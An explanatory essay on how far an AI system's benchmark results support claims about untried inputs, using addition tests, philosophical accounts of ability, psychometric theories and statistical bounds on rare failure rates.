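# Whether an AI system's test results generalise to inputs nobody has tried

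## What a capability claim says about untried inputs

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do some kind of task, such as adding numbers or translating Welsh. It is based on a limited number of tested inputs but also covers inputs nobody has tried. Someone who buys a system because "it can add" will type in sums of their own, few of which were in the test. Philosophers have long asked what justifies drawing conclusions about untried cases from tried ones, which they call the problem of induction. Software engineers face the same question whenever they test a program on some inputs and release it for all the others. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also difficult to test because the same task can be worded in countless ways, and rewording it can change the answer even when the task stays the same.

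### Testing a language model

A language model replies to a prompt one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random, repeating the process until the reply is complete. So the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but replies vary somewhat even at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). One cause is the way providers process requests in batches. The paper recommends several attempts at each item.

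When a model attempts a task several times, testers have to decide what counts as success. They write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a certain sum right, and its attempts are independent, then over five attempts pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%.

The tester also needs a rule for scoring the replies, and the choice of rule can matter even for addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how well models add, scored each reply by removing the commas and looking for the string of digits closest to the right sum. If the right sum is 1234, this rule accepts the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234" because of the space. A claim based on such a test depends on these conventions, even if the person making it doesn't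 know them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability that people take it to measure. A benchmark of sums whose answers were all below 100 would have poor construct validity as a test of addition in general, however carefully its makers scored it.

A query is a single instance of a task, and a prompt is the exact text that presents the query to the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use two-digit addition to explain the difference. The query is a pair of numbers (x, y), and a rule such as "What is x + y?" turns it into a prompt. They call such a rule a prompting strategy. Another rule, "Find the sum of x and y", gives a different prompt for the same query, with the same right answer. Two prompts related in this way are equivalent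 prompts.

### Three hundred sums and six claims

Suppose a tester draws 300 pairs of whole numbers at random, each number anywhere from 0 to 9,999, and puts every pair to a model in one wording: "What is 4817 + 396?", with the numbers changed each time. The model gets all 300 right, on one attempt each. Several claims might rest on this result. In rough order of reach, they are:

1. The model adds these 300 pairs correctly in this wording.
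2. It adds all pairs of numbers of up to four digits correctly in this wording.
3. It adds the same pairs correctly in other wordings.
4. It adds longer numbers correctly.
5. It adds correctly when the sums come up inside real accounts.
6. It adds correctly even when someone picks the sums to make it fail.

The order is only rough, because the claims do not contain one another. A model might add fifty-digit numbers correctly in the tested wording but get two-digit sums wrong when the question is worded differently.

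Even the claim that the model adds the 300 pairs correctly goes a little beyond the record, because it implies that the model would get them right again, and the record shows only that it did so once.

Generalising to all sums of this size is a much bigger step. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, ordered pairs, and the tester has tried three in every million. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The uncertainty differs, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. Because the tested pairs were drawn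 at random, the results give some reason to think that failures are rare among the untried pairs, though they cannot show that there are none.

Whether errors are rare depends on how often each pair comes up. A claim's target domain is the set of inputs the claim is about, together with their frequencies. When a tester draws uniformly from 0 to 9,999, about 81% of the pairs consist of two four-digit numbers, and only one pair in 10,000 has both numbers below 100. A model that got all of these small sums wrong and every other sum right would still have a 97% chance of a perfect score on the 300 test pairs. That defect hardly matters if the target domain is uniform random pairs. But a teacher who wants help with sums like 23 + 34 would get a wrong answer every time, even though all of those sums belong to the set from which the tester drew.

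A test's coverage is the part of the target domain that the tried inputs give evidence about. It must be larger than the list of tried inputs, or testing would be pointless, but people dispute how much larger it is.

The example samples 300 sums but only one wording. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a test item as the result of two draws, first a question and then one of the many natural ways to phrase it. Benchmark makers usually pick many questions and write one phrasing for each, so the wording at least varies between questions. The addition test lacks even that variety, and adding more sums in the same words would not supply it. Bie and colleagues also used one wording for their main results ("What is A + B? Write just the answer."). They tried several others and found none that gave significantly better accuracy. They add that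 an intelligent system should not depend much on the form of the prompt so long as the intent is clear. That is a view about what counts as intelligence, and it does not establish whether a given model meets the standard.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested longer numbers in October 2026, giving ten language models 20 random sums at each of five lengths, again in one wording. The three strongest models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

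| Digits per number | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 100 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 300 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

A tester who stopped at 100 digits would have seen no errors. But Bie and colleagues found that most of the 2025 models they tested already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. Accuracy also did not always fall steadily with length. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so a tester who tried only lengths of 30, 60 and 90 would have overestimated its accuracy at the lengths in between.

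Real accounts differ from bare sums in several ways at once. The numbers carry currency signs and sit in columns beside dates and subtotals, so the model has to work out which ones to add. Prices ending in 99 also make carrying more common than it is among random numbers. Testers use the term external validity for the degree to which test results hold in actual use. There is some evidence that a model's skill with bare numbers is a poor guide to how well it will handle real accounts. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared models on isolated numerical tasks and on arithmetic embedded in text. On the isolated tasks, Google's Gemini 3, with its reasoning set to the minimum, scored 92.5% against 76.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the embedded arithmetic, it scored 77.2% against 84.8%. The two tests differ in more than the surrounding text, so the reversal is only a hint.

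The last claim on the list is about adversarial inputs, which someone finds by searching for a failure. A high average score is weak evidence about them if the failures cluster somewhere a searcher can find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from addition. Three checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) scored between 96.8% and 100% on sums in which a carry runs through every digit. They scored between 65.6% and 73.8% on sums that look as if they contain a long chain of carries but don't. Anyone who knows this can write a test on which the same model will score well or badly.

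### What "the model can add" leaves open

The sentence "the model can add" contains no "all" or "some", so anyone who wants to check it has to decide whether the model must succeed with every equivalent prompt or at least one, and on all the sums in the target domain or most of them. The four combinations are different claims, and different observations would refute them.

| Claim | What would refute it |
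|---|---|
| With some wording, it gets most sums right | Every wording leads to many failures |
| With some wording, it gets all sums right | Every wording leads to at least one failure |
| With every wording, it gets most sums right | One wording leads to many failures |
| With every wording, it gets all sums right | One sum fails in one wording |

The 300 results bear most directly on the first claim, for which one good wording is enough. They are compatible with the falsity of the other three. A single wrong answer, by contrast, refutes the last claim and leaves the first almost untouched. (Since replies vary between runs, "gets right" needs a threshold too, such as 99 attempts in 100.)

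Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who work in machine learning mostly have a claim of the "some wording" kind in mind, in which a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompting strategy and a temperature setting, under which it reliably succeeds across queries. They argue that an ability requires more than this, but the claim already requires the same conditions to serve for all the queries. If the tester could choose a new prompt for each addition problem, the claim would be nearly empty, because the prompt for 4817 + 396 could contain the answer, 5213.

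"Every wording" also needs a limit, because the claim that a model can add doesn't mean it must give the sum when asked for a limerick about 4817 + 396. The natural limit is the set of equivalent prompts, though people will disagree about whether that set includes a prompt full of spelling mistakes or one in Finnish.

What counts as "the model" can also vary. Bie and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. When it could run code, the model usually wrote a short program to do the sum and made far fewer mistakes. Whether that counts as the model adding depends on what the person asking wants to know.

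### Agreeing on the results and disagreeing about the claim

Imagine a shopkeeper and an engineer who both accept the 300 results. The shopkeeper's till will send the model pairs of prices in the tested wording, and the shopkeeper says that the model can add. The engineer is building a chat service in which customers type whatever they like, and says that nobody has shown that the model can add. The tester then repeats the 300 sums in a second wording, "Work out the total of 4817 and 396", and the model gets 90 of them wrong. This justifies the engineer's doubt but doesn't affect the shopkeeper's claim, because the till uses only the tested wording. The shopkeeper was talking about that wording and the engineer about every wording, so they could have settled the argument by saying which they meant.

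Other disagreements remain even when both people agree on what is being claimed. Suppose the shopkeeper and the engineer are considering the same claim, that the model gets nearly all sums of twenty-digit numbers right in the tested wording. The shopkeeper expects it to be true, reasoning that a model which handles carries in four-digit sums has learned column addition, which works the same way at any length. The engineer reasons that training data contain many short sums and few long ones, so the model may get short sums right by a method that fails on longer ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) offer a premise for each view in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They observe that adding digits makes the input longer without changing the rule, and they argue that a finite run of correct answers does not by itself show that a model has learned the rule. The shopkeeper and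 the engineer can accept both points, and all 300 results, and still disagree about twenty-digit sums.

They differ in what they assume about how short sums and long ones are connected, and the results do not contain that assumption. A list of successes implies nothing about an input outside the list without an assumption of this kind. Jo and Wilson say of benchmarks in general that treating a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

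Generalising from a failure also requires an assumption, though people notice this less often. A wrong answer to 4817 + 396 may be a slip that the model would not repeat on the next run, or it may come from a problem with carrying that affects thousands of other sums. In Mohsenvand's test, Gemini 4 Argon missed 11 of the thousand-digit sums. In eight of those, the reply used up the allowance of 32,768 tokens, which the scoring rule counted as wrong. Anyone who concludes that the model cannot add such numbers is assuming that more tokens would not have helped.

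Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show what it can do, through better prompts, worked examples, tools or more attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model Mohsenvand tested, solved 3 of 220 addition and multiplication problems when it wrote out its reasoning first, and ran out of tokens on the rest. It solved 23 when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

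## What it is for a system to have a capability

Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 3 problems in one test and 23 in another that differed only in how the model had to answer. If the ability to do sums belongs to the model itself, the lower score understates it, and the higher one may too. Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion, and competence, which is the underlying capacity that it may or may not show on that occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 because people who know a language still make mistakes when they speak it.

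### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has slipped. The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out. But someone who speaks only English and cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. A wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether a person or machine lacks the knowledge or failed to use it.

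Psychologists try to find out whether a failure reflects a missing competence or an obstacle to using it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity and lacked only the motor control to act on it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but this may be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes a missing competence the more likely explanation.

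A base language model has had no training in following instructions. It may be unable to reply in the format a test demands, yet still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). To measure such gaps in models that handle both images and text, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's "natural capability" at a task as its chance of success without help, and its "intrinsic capability" as its chance of success when the tester supplies correct results for the steps on which the task depends. A model that misreads the digits in a photographed sum, but adds them correctly once someone has typed them out, would have a low natural and a high intrinsic capability.

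Some researchers prefer to define capability without reference to competence. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and calls it "clearly observable". The aim is to avoid crediting models with inner states that nobody has observed. On this definition the small Qwen model has two capabilities, one for each way of answering, but neither result can be used to predict how it will perform under a third protocol. Harding and Sharadin object that people sensibly ascribe capabilities for which no benchmark exists, such as organising a particular user's calendar, so a benchmark cannot be part of the definition.

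### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin develop their definition of a capability by criticising a deliberately naive procedure, in which a tester gives a model one query and concludes that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so a definition of ability has to take account of reliability. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one of them is "57", it will start its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right answer about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of at least one such reply in a million attempts (its pass@k, where k is a million) is above 99.99%. Nobody would say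 that UNIFORM can add, so when k is very large, a high pass@k is not enough for a model to have an ability.

Kevin may also fail because the room is dark or he is distracted, even though he still has the ability. A definition of capability therefore has to separate competence from performance and explain how a system's ability can stay the same while its results vary with the prompt or the sampling method.

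The third requirement is non-coincidence, which concerns why the system succeeds. Suppose Kevin judges every vase correctly because he has memorised their labels from seeing them before, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He is reliable on these vases, but his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. A model with contaminated training data is like Kevin in the first case, and a model that relies on a shortcut is like him in the second. Testers can sometimes expose a shortcut by altering the test items.

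Requiring a model to succeed reliably does not rule out every coincidental success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a question as within a model's capability if its chance of solving the question is far enough above zero to exclude lucky guesses. If the model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and the question counts as outside its capability. This handles the case of UNIFORM. But a model that has memorised the answer to a question may give it every time, and so would pass any threshold.

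Unsupported successes also turn up in current tests. *DataTrace* (2026) examined AI agents that trace a fault in data to its root cause, and found that the evidence did not support between 15% and 23% of their correct answers, depending on the model. This share showed no clear trend from weaker to stronger models, so an evaluator cannot assume that a higher-scoring model has a smaller share of such answers.

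"Reliability" has two meanings here. Harding and Sharadin mean success across many queries. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses the word for success across repeated attempts at the same task, and treats it as separate from capability. Suppose a model solves nine tasks out of ten on all four attempts, and then its surroundings change. It might now solve six tasks every time and four never, which is a loss of capability. Or it might still solve nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, which is a loss of reliability. Both could produce a pass rate of 60%. The difference matters a great deal to someone who can check the answers and try again, because they could get nine tasks solved in the second case but only six in the first.

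### The orthodox analysis and the smuggled answer

The "some wording" claim of the previous section is close to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which holds that a model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. These conditions can even include the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin suggest, as a rule of thumb, that anything that stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. By that rule, a code tool that is always on is part of the model, while one that testers switch on and off is a background condition.

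The orthodox analysis meets the first two requirements. It requires reliability and allows for failures under poor conditions. Harding and Sharadin reject it because it also counts coincidental successes. In their example, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies 57, which is right, but it has only followed an instruction to repeat a number.

This prompt is not yet a counterexample to the orthodox analysis, because it fails on nearly every other sum, so the model does not succeed reliably across queries. The memorised vases have a similar weakness, since Kevin would fail on vases he had never seen. A defender of the analysis can say that the tester tried too few queries. A prompting strategy that does the addition itself is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin allow any rule that turns queries into prompts, and one such rule is to calculate x + y and then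 write "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the sum and then the question. A model that can copy a number would succeed on every pair. The orthodox analysis would then imply that the model can add, even though all the adding happened before it received the prompt.

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to count only the cases in which the model is attempting the task. On their analysis, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for short, and do not claim that models have intentions.

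One proposed behavioural test of whether an output is directed at the task has two conditions. The output must change when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, and it must stay the same under irrelevant changes. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, and rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is irrelevant. The table gives the outputs to expect from a model that adds when asked for a sum and otherwise follows the instruction it is given.

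| Prompt | Output when 23 becomes 24 | Output when the question is in other words | Best explanation of the original 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | Repeating the number |
| The same question after an instruction to reply with any number from 50 to 60 at random | Varies | Varies | Picking a number |

A model choosing at random from eleven whole numbers would still have a one in eleven chance of producing 57 again, so a careful tester would use several rewordings. Since language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the tester also needs to repeat the original prompt to see how much the answer varies without rewording.

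Harding and Sharadin use the distinction between trying and succeeding to describe what different prompts do. In their view, worked examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the task. When a score goes up, a tester could use the behavioural test to find out which of these has happened.

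### Who decides which changes are relevant

Harding and Sharadin hold that whether a change to the input is relevant depends on the task and the setting. A change is relevant if it alters the query rather than only its presentation. Testers should use only changes that could occur in deployment, so someone testing a model for an English-language till has no reason to translate the question into Finnish. Two testers with different target domains may therefore disagree about whether the same output was an attempt at addition until each states their domain.

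When the prompt contains the answer, the tester has to decide what to change. If the tester changes 23 to 24 and uses the rule to generate a new prompt, the instruction becomes "output 58", and the model appears to respond to the numbers. The tester can see that the correct answer was a coincidence only by changing the question and leaving the instruction alone.

Taken literally, the requirement that the output change when the query does gives a wrong result for some sums. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters the query, but the answer is still 57, so a model that adds should give the same output. The requirement should be that the output changes as adding predicts. This pair of sums is useful because it distinguishes adding from multiplying. A system that multiplied every pair would satisfy both conditions on most changes, since its output would change with the numbers and stay the same under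 rewording, but between these two sums its output would go from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin's more general advice, to look for changes on which rival explanations predict different outputs, covers this case better than the two conditions do.

The test is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, nearly any change to the wording changes what the model has to translate, so there may be no irrelevant changes left to make. Harding and Sharadin admit this, and also that behaviour never settles which explanation is best. Each altered prompt is one more tried input, and a method that gives the same answers as addition on all of them could still give different answers on other inputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model to find out.

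### Discarding the outputs where the model did not try

To evaluate a model by this analysis, a tester collects outputs under several sets of background conditions, discards those that are not attempts at the task, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct. This could discard evidence against a capability claim. Suppose a model gets 210 sums right and 90 wrong. When the tester rewords the questions, the 210 right answers stay the same and the 90 wrong ones change to other wrong numbers. The tester therefore discards the 90 wrong answers as non-attempts, and the score rises from 70% to 100%.

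The example is invented, but the pattern is plausible. A sum has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model with no consistent method for some sums will tend to vary its answers to those sums. The filter would then remove failures more often than successes.

The claim can still turn out to be false. A model that always forgets to carry would answer 52 to 23 + 39, would keep that answer when the tester reworded the question, and would change it when the numbers changed. Its answers therefore count as attempts, and they are wrong. The procedure exposes consistent errors like these but misses erratic ones, which would also be a problem for a shopkeeper who relies on a till's totals.

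Harding and Sharadin offer some protection against this. They say the tester should decide in advance what counts as trying, and should trust the result less the more outputs are removed, though they give no figure for how many is too many. When people care about what the model will do in practice, they also suggest reporting how often it tries. In the example, the tester would report that the model attempted 70% of the sums and got all of those right, so the shopkeeper would know about the 90 failures.

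*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model's having it. One of its examples is the word "strawberry", which may reach a model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". A model that has no direct access to the letters and miscounts them is more like a person with poor eyesight than like one who cannot count. This kind of explanation is acceptable because a tester can check it. If the model still miscounts when given the letters one by one, the tokens were not the whole problem. Similarly, a tester who accepts that a model failed because it was not trying should be able to name a condition under which it would try.

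### Red candy, missed putts and perfect training

Philosophers have defined ability in terms of trying since the early twentieth century. In the simplest version, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still had the ability to make it. In the other direction, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He cannot bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one, even though he would if he chose to.

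The missed putt is only a small problem for Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires reliable success but allows an occasional miss. Lehrer's candy example is a more serious problem, and they describe a machine version of it. Developers often train models on people's preferences between outputs to stop them producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try, since the right prompt or a little further training brings the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever make the model try, it would be natural to say that the ability had gone, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

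UNIFORM's outputs are never directed at addition, so there is no case in which it tries to add and fails. If the conditional requires only that no such cases exist, UNIFORM satisfies it for every task. The analysis must therefore require a decent number of attempts as well as success in them.

For the case of perfect training, Harding and Sharadin point to a repair by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), on which a person can do something if some action is "practically available" to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The encyclopedia objects that this doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not to another. Harding and Sharadin answer this for language models by treating an action as available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. Availability is then a matter of degree. Because the likelihood depends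 on the prompt, saying that a model cannot do something is a claim about every prompt that anyone might write.

*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) argues that Mandelkern and colleagues' version of the conditional analysis does not escape Lehrer's objection. Kearl and Wallace argue that the best recent accounts of this type face counterexamples and are also circular, because they take for granted that an agent can perform basic actions. Kearl and Wallace accept that assumption in a theory of what "can" means, but not in a theory of what ability is. Harding and Sharadin mainly want a procedure for deciding whether particular claims about models are true, so the circularity objection is less serious for them than the counterexamples.

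Another old problem is that something can block an ability without removing it. A glass packed in styrofoam is fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say, a model behind a flawless content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but the model and filter together lack it. Someone can also have an ability in a narrow setting but lack it in general. If an auctioneer only ever shows Kevin vases that Kevin has memorised, Kevin can detect forgeries in that job. Whether a success is a coincidence therefore depends on the target domain. A stored table of all 100 million sums of two numbers from 0 to 9,999 would be a good way to add within that range, but it would not help with 10,000 + 1.

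### How two theories read the same scores

Jo and Wilson approach the problem through psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. They want evaluators to state which theory of capability they are using, but do not defend any one theory themselves.

Most benchmark reports rely on classical test theory without naming it. In this theory an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error that averages zero, so the natural estimate of ability is the average score, and every question counts equally. In item response theory, ability is a hidden quantity that makes success more or less likely depending on the question. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

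P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Suppose one model gets 80% on questions of difficulty 0 and another gets 80% on questions of difficulty 1. Classical test theory gives both the same score, which implies nothing about how either would do on the other set. Under item response theory, an 80% chance of success means ability exceeds difficulty by about 1.4, so the first model has an ability of about 1.4 and the second about 2.4. The theory also predicts how each model would do on the set it hasn't tried. The first should get about 60% on the harder questions, and the second about 92% on the easier ones.

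Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 variants of each question. The models' rankings were mostly the same under both. One Qwen model was equally accurate at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category and at picking the sarcastic one of two statements. But its ability estimate was lower for sarcasm, because the category questions were harder.

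"Harder" here means harder for these seven models. Jo and Wilson estimated the difficulties from the models' answers and scaled the abilities to average zero, so a model's estimated ability depends partly on which other models took the test. A question that no model has tried has no estimated difficulty yet, so someone would have to guess it from the question's features. That guess could easily be wrong. For example, it would be wrong to assume that GPT-5 becomes steadily less accurate as sums get longer.

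Other theories divide ability into skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills may still slip, and one without them may guess correctly or find a shortcut, so the theory allows for competence without performance and the reverse. Jo and Wilson compared a model of this type with one that added world knowledge as a further skill. The language models had done badly at recommending films, which the simpler theory could attribute only to poor social reasoning. The richer theory could attribute it to poor world knowledge instead, and it gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. The two theories therefore give different forecasts of how a language model will handle a social question unrelated to films.

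Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use benchmarks as quick tools, when all they need is a number that goes up as the product improves. But they point out that people also quote these numbers as evidence of general progress, and the hidden assumptions matter there. Others would judge a test purely by how well it predicts results in actual use. Jo and Wilson agree that this is what finally matters, and hold that an explicit theory helps to show what the test is predicting. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether another plausible theory would change the conclusion.

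Accounts of capability differ in how they treat the wording of a question. To keep ability measurable, Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of different natural phrasings average out to zero, so a model's true score is its average over phrasings. Harding and Sharadin look instead for the conditions in which the model does best. The model from the previous section got all 300 sums right in one wording and 210 right in another. If both wordings are equally common, averaging gives it a score of 85%. By Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model can add, provided that enough of its answers count as attempts, and the 90 errors show only that the second wording is a bad way to ask.

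## What a random sample of inputs can show

A model's average score on two wordings is a poor guide to its score on a third unless something connects the three. Random sampling provides a connection without requiring a theory of how the model works. If a tester draws each input at random from the target domain, so that every input is as likely to come up in the test as in the domain, the tester can calculate how likely the test was to find a failure, wherever the failures lie. Testers can rarely sample this way, but the calculation shows how much testing could justify at best.

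### Three hundred successes and no failures

If a model's failure rate in the target domain is p, the probability that it answers n independent random inputs correctly is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 2% of sums would get 300 random sums all right in about one test in 430, while a model that fails on 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. A perfect score on 300 random sums is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 2% but hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

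Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves standing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 sums the bound is 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of the 100 million pairs. It could still get nearly a million of them wrong. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

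"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A tester who first treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would be 95% sure after the test that the model's rate was below 0.99%, so the two approaches agree in this case.

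The bound does not depend on the size of the domain. Three hundred random pairs of fifty-digit numbers would give the same bound for fifty-digit addition, although there are vastly more such pairs. But the bound applies only to a rate, so it gives the teacher no assurance about 23 + 34, because small sums are too rare in this domain to affect the rate much. It can support a claim that the model gets *most* sums right, but even 99 million successes would leave open whether it gets *all* of them right.

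### A failure rate of one in a million

By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that means three million sums. A model with a failure rate just below one in a million would have only a 5% chance of getting them all right. A model with a tenth of that failure rate would do so 74% of the time, so a developer who wants a good chance of showing that the rate is below one in a million needs a model whose rate is well below that.

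Rates this low matter for systems with many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if a service handles a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will produce one harmful reply a day on average.

Safety-critical software needs far lower failure rates, and two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the computer would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among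 10,000 copies.

Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extend the trend. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

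Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. If the person started with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running as long again as it already has, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion. A tester who can run the program for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million, must more or less believe before testing that it will last a million hours.

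Such a belief would need support from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources of support and found each too weak. If a company's development method has worked in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project an 11/12 chance of success, which is far too low. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining the evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

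These arguments need adjusting for language models. A computer can manage three million short sums, but nobody can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception. If a system receives only one input a month in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the flight standard in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli added that someone must also check the answers, which often takes longer than producing them.

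Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after computers had become much faster. They still held that no one can show, before a system is used, that it meets the most demanding requirements, though they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. When simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, they wrote, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. The scoring rule that Bie and colleagues used for sums can mark a wrong answer as correct, and a few such errors decide the result of a test for one-in-a-million failures.

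### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

Researchers have recently tried to improve on the 3/n rule by collecting more information from each query. An ordinary test records whether a query produced a bad reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability that each query would produce one, which might be one in a thousand for one query and one in a billion for another. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set will usually include queries with even higher ones.

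To forecast the highest risk among a larger number of queries, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reason to expect that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries than they tested. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

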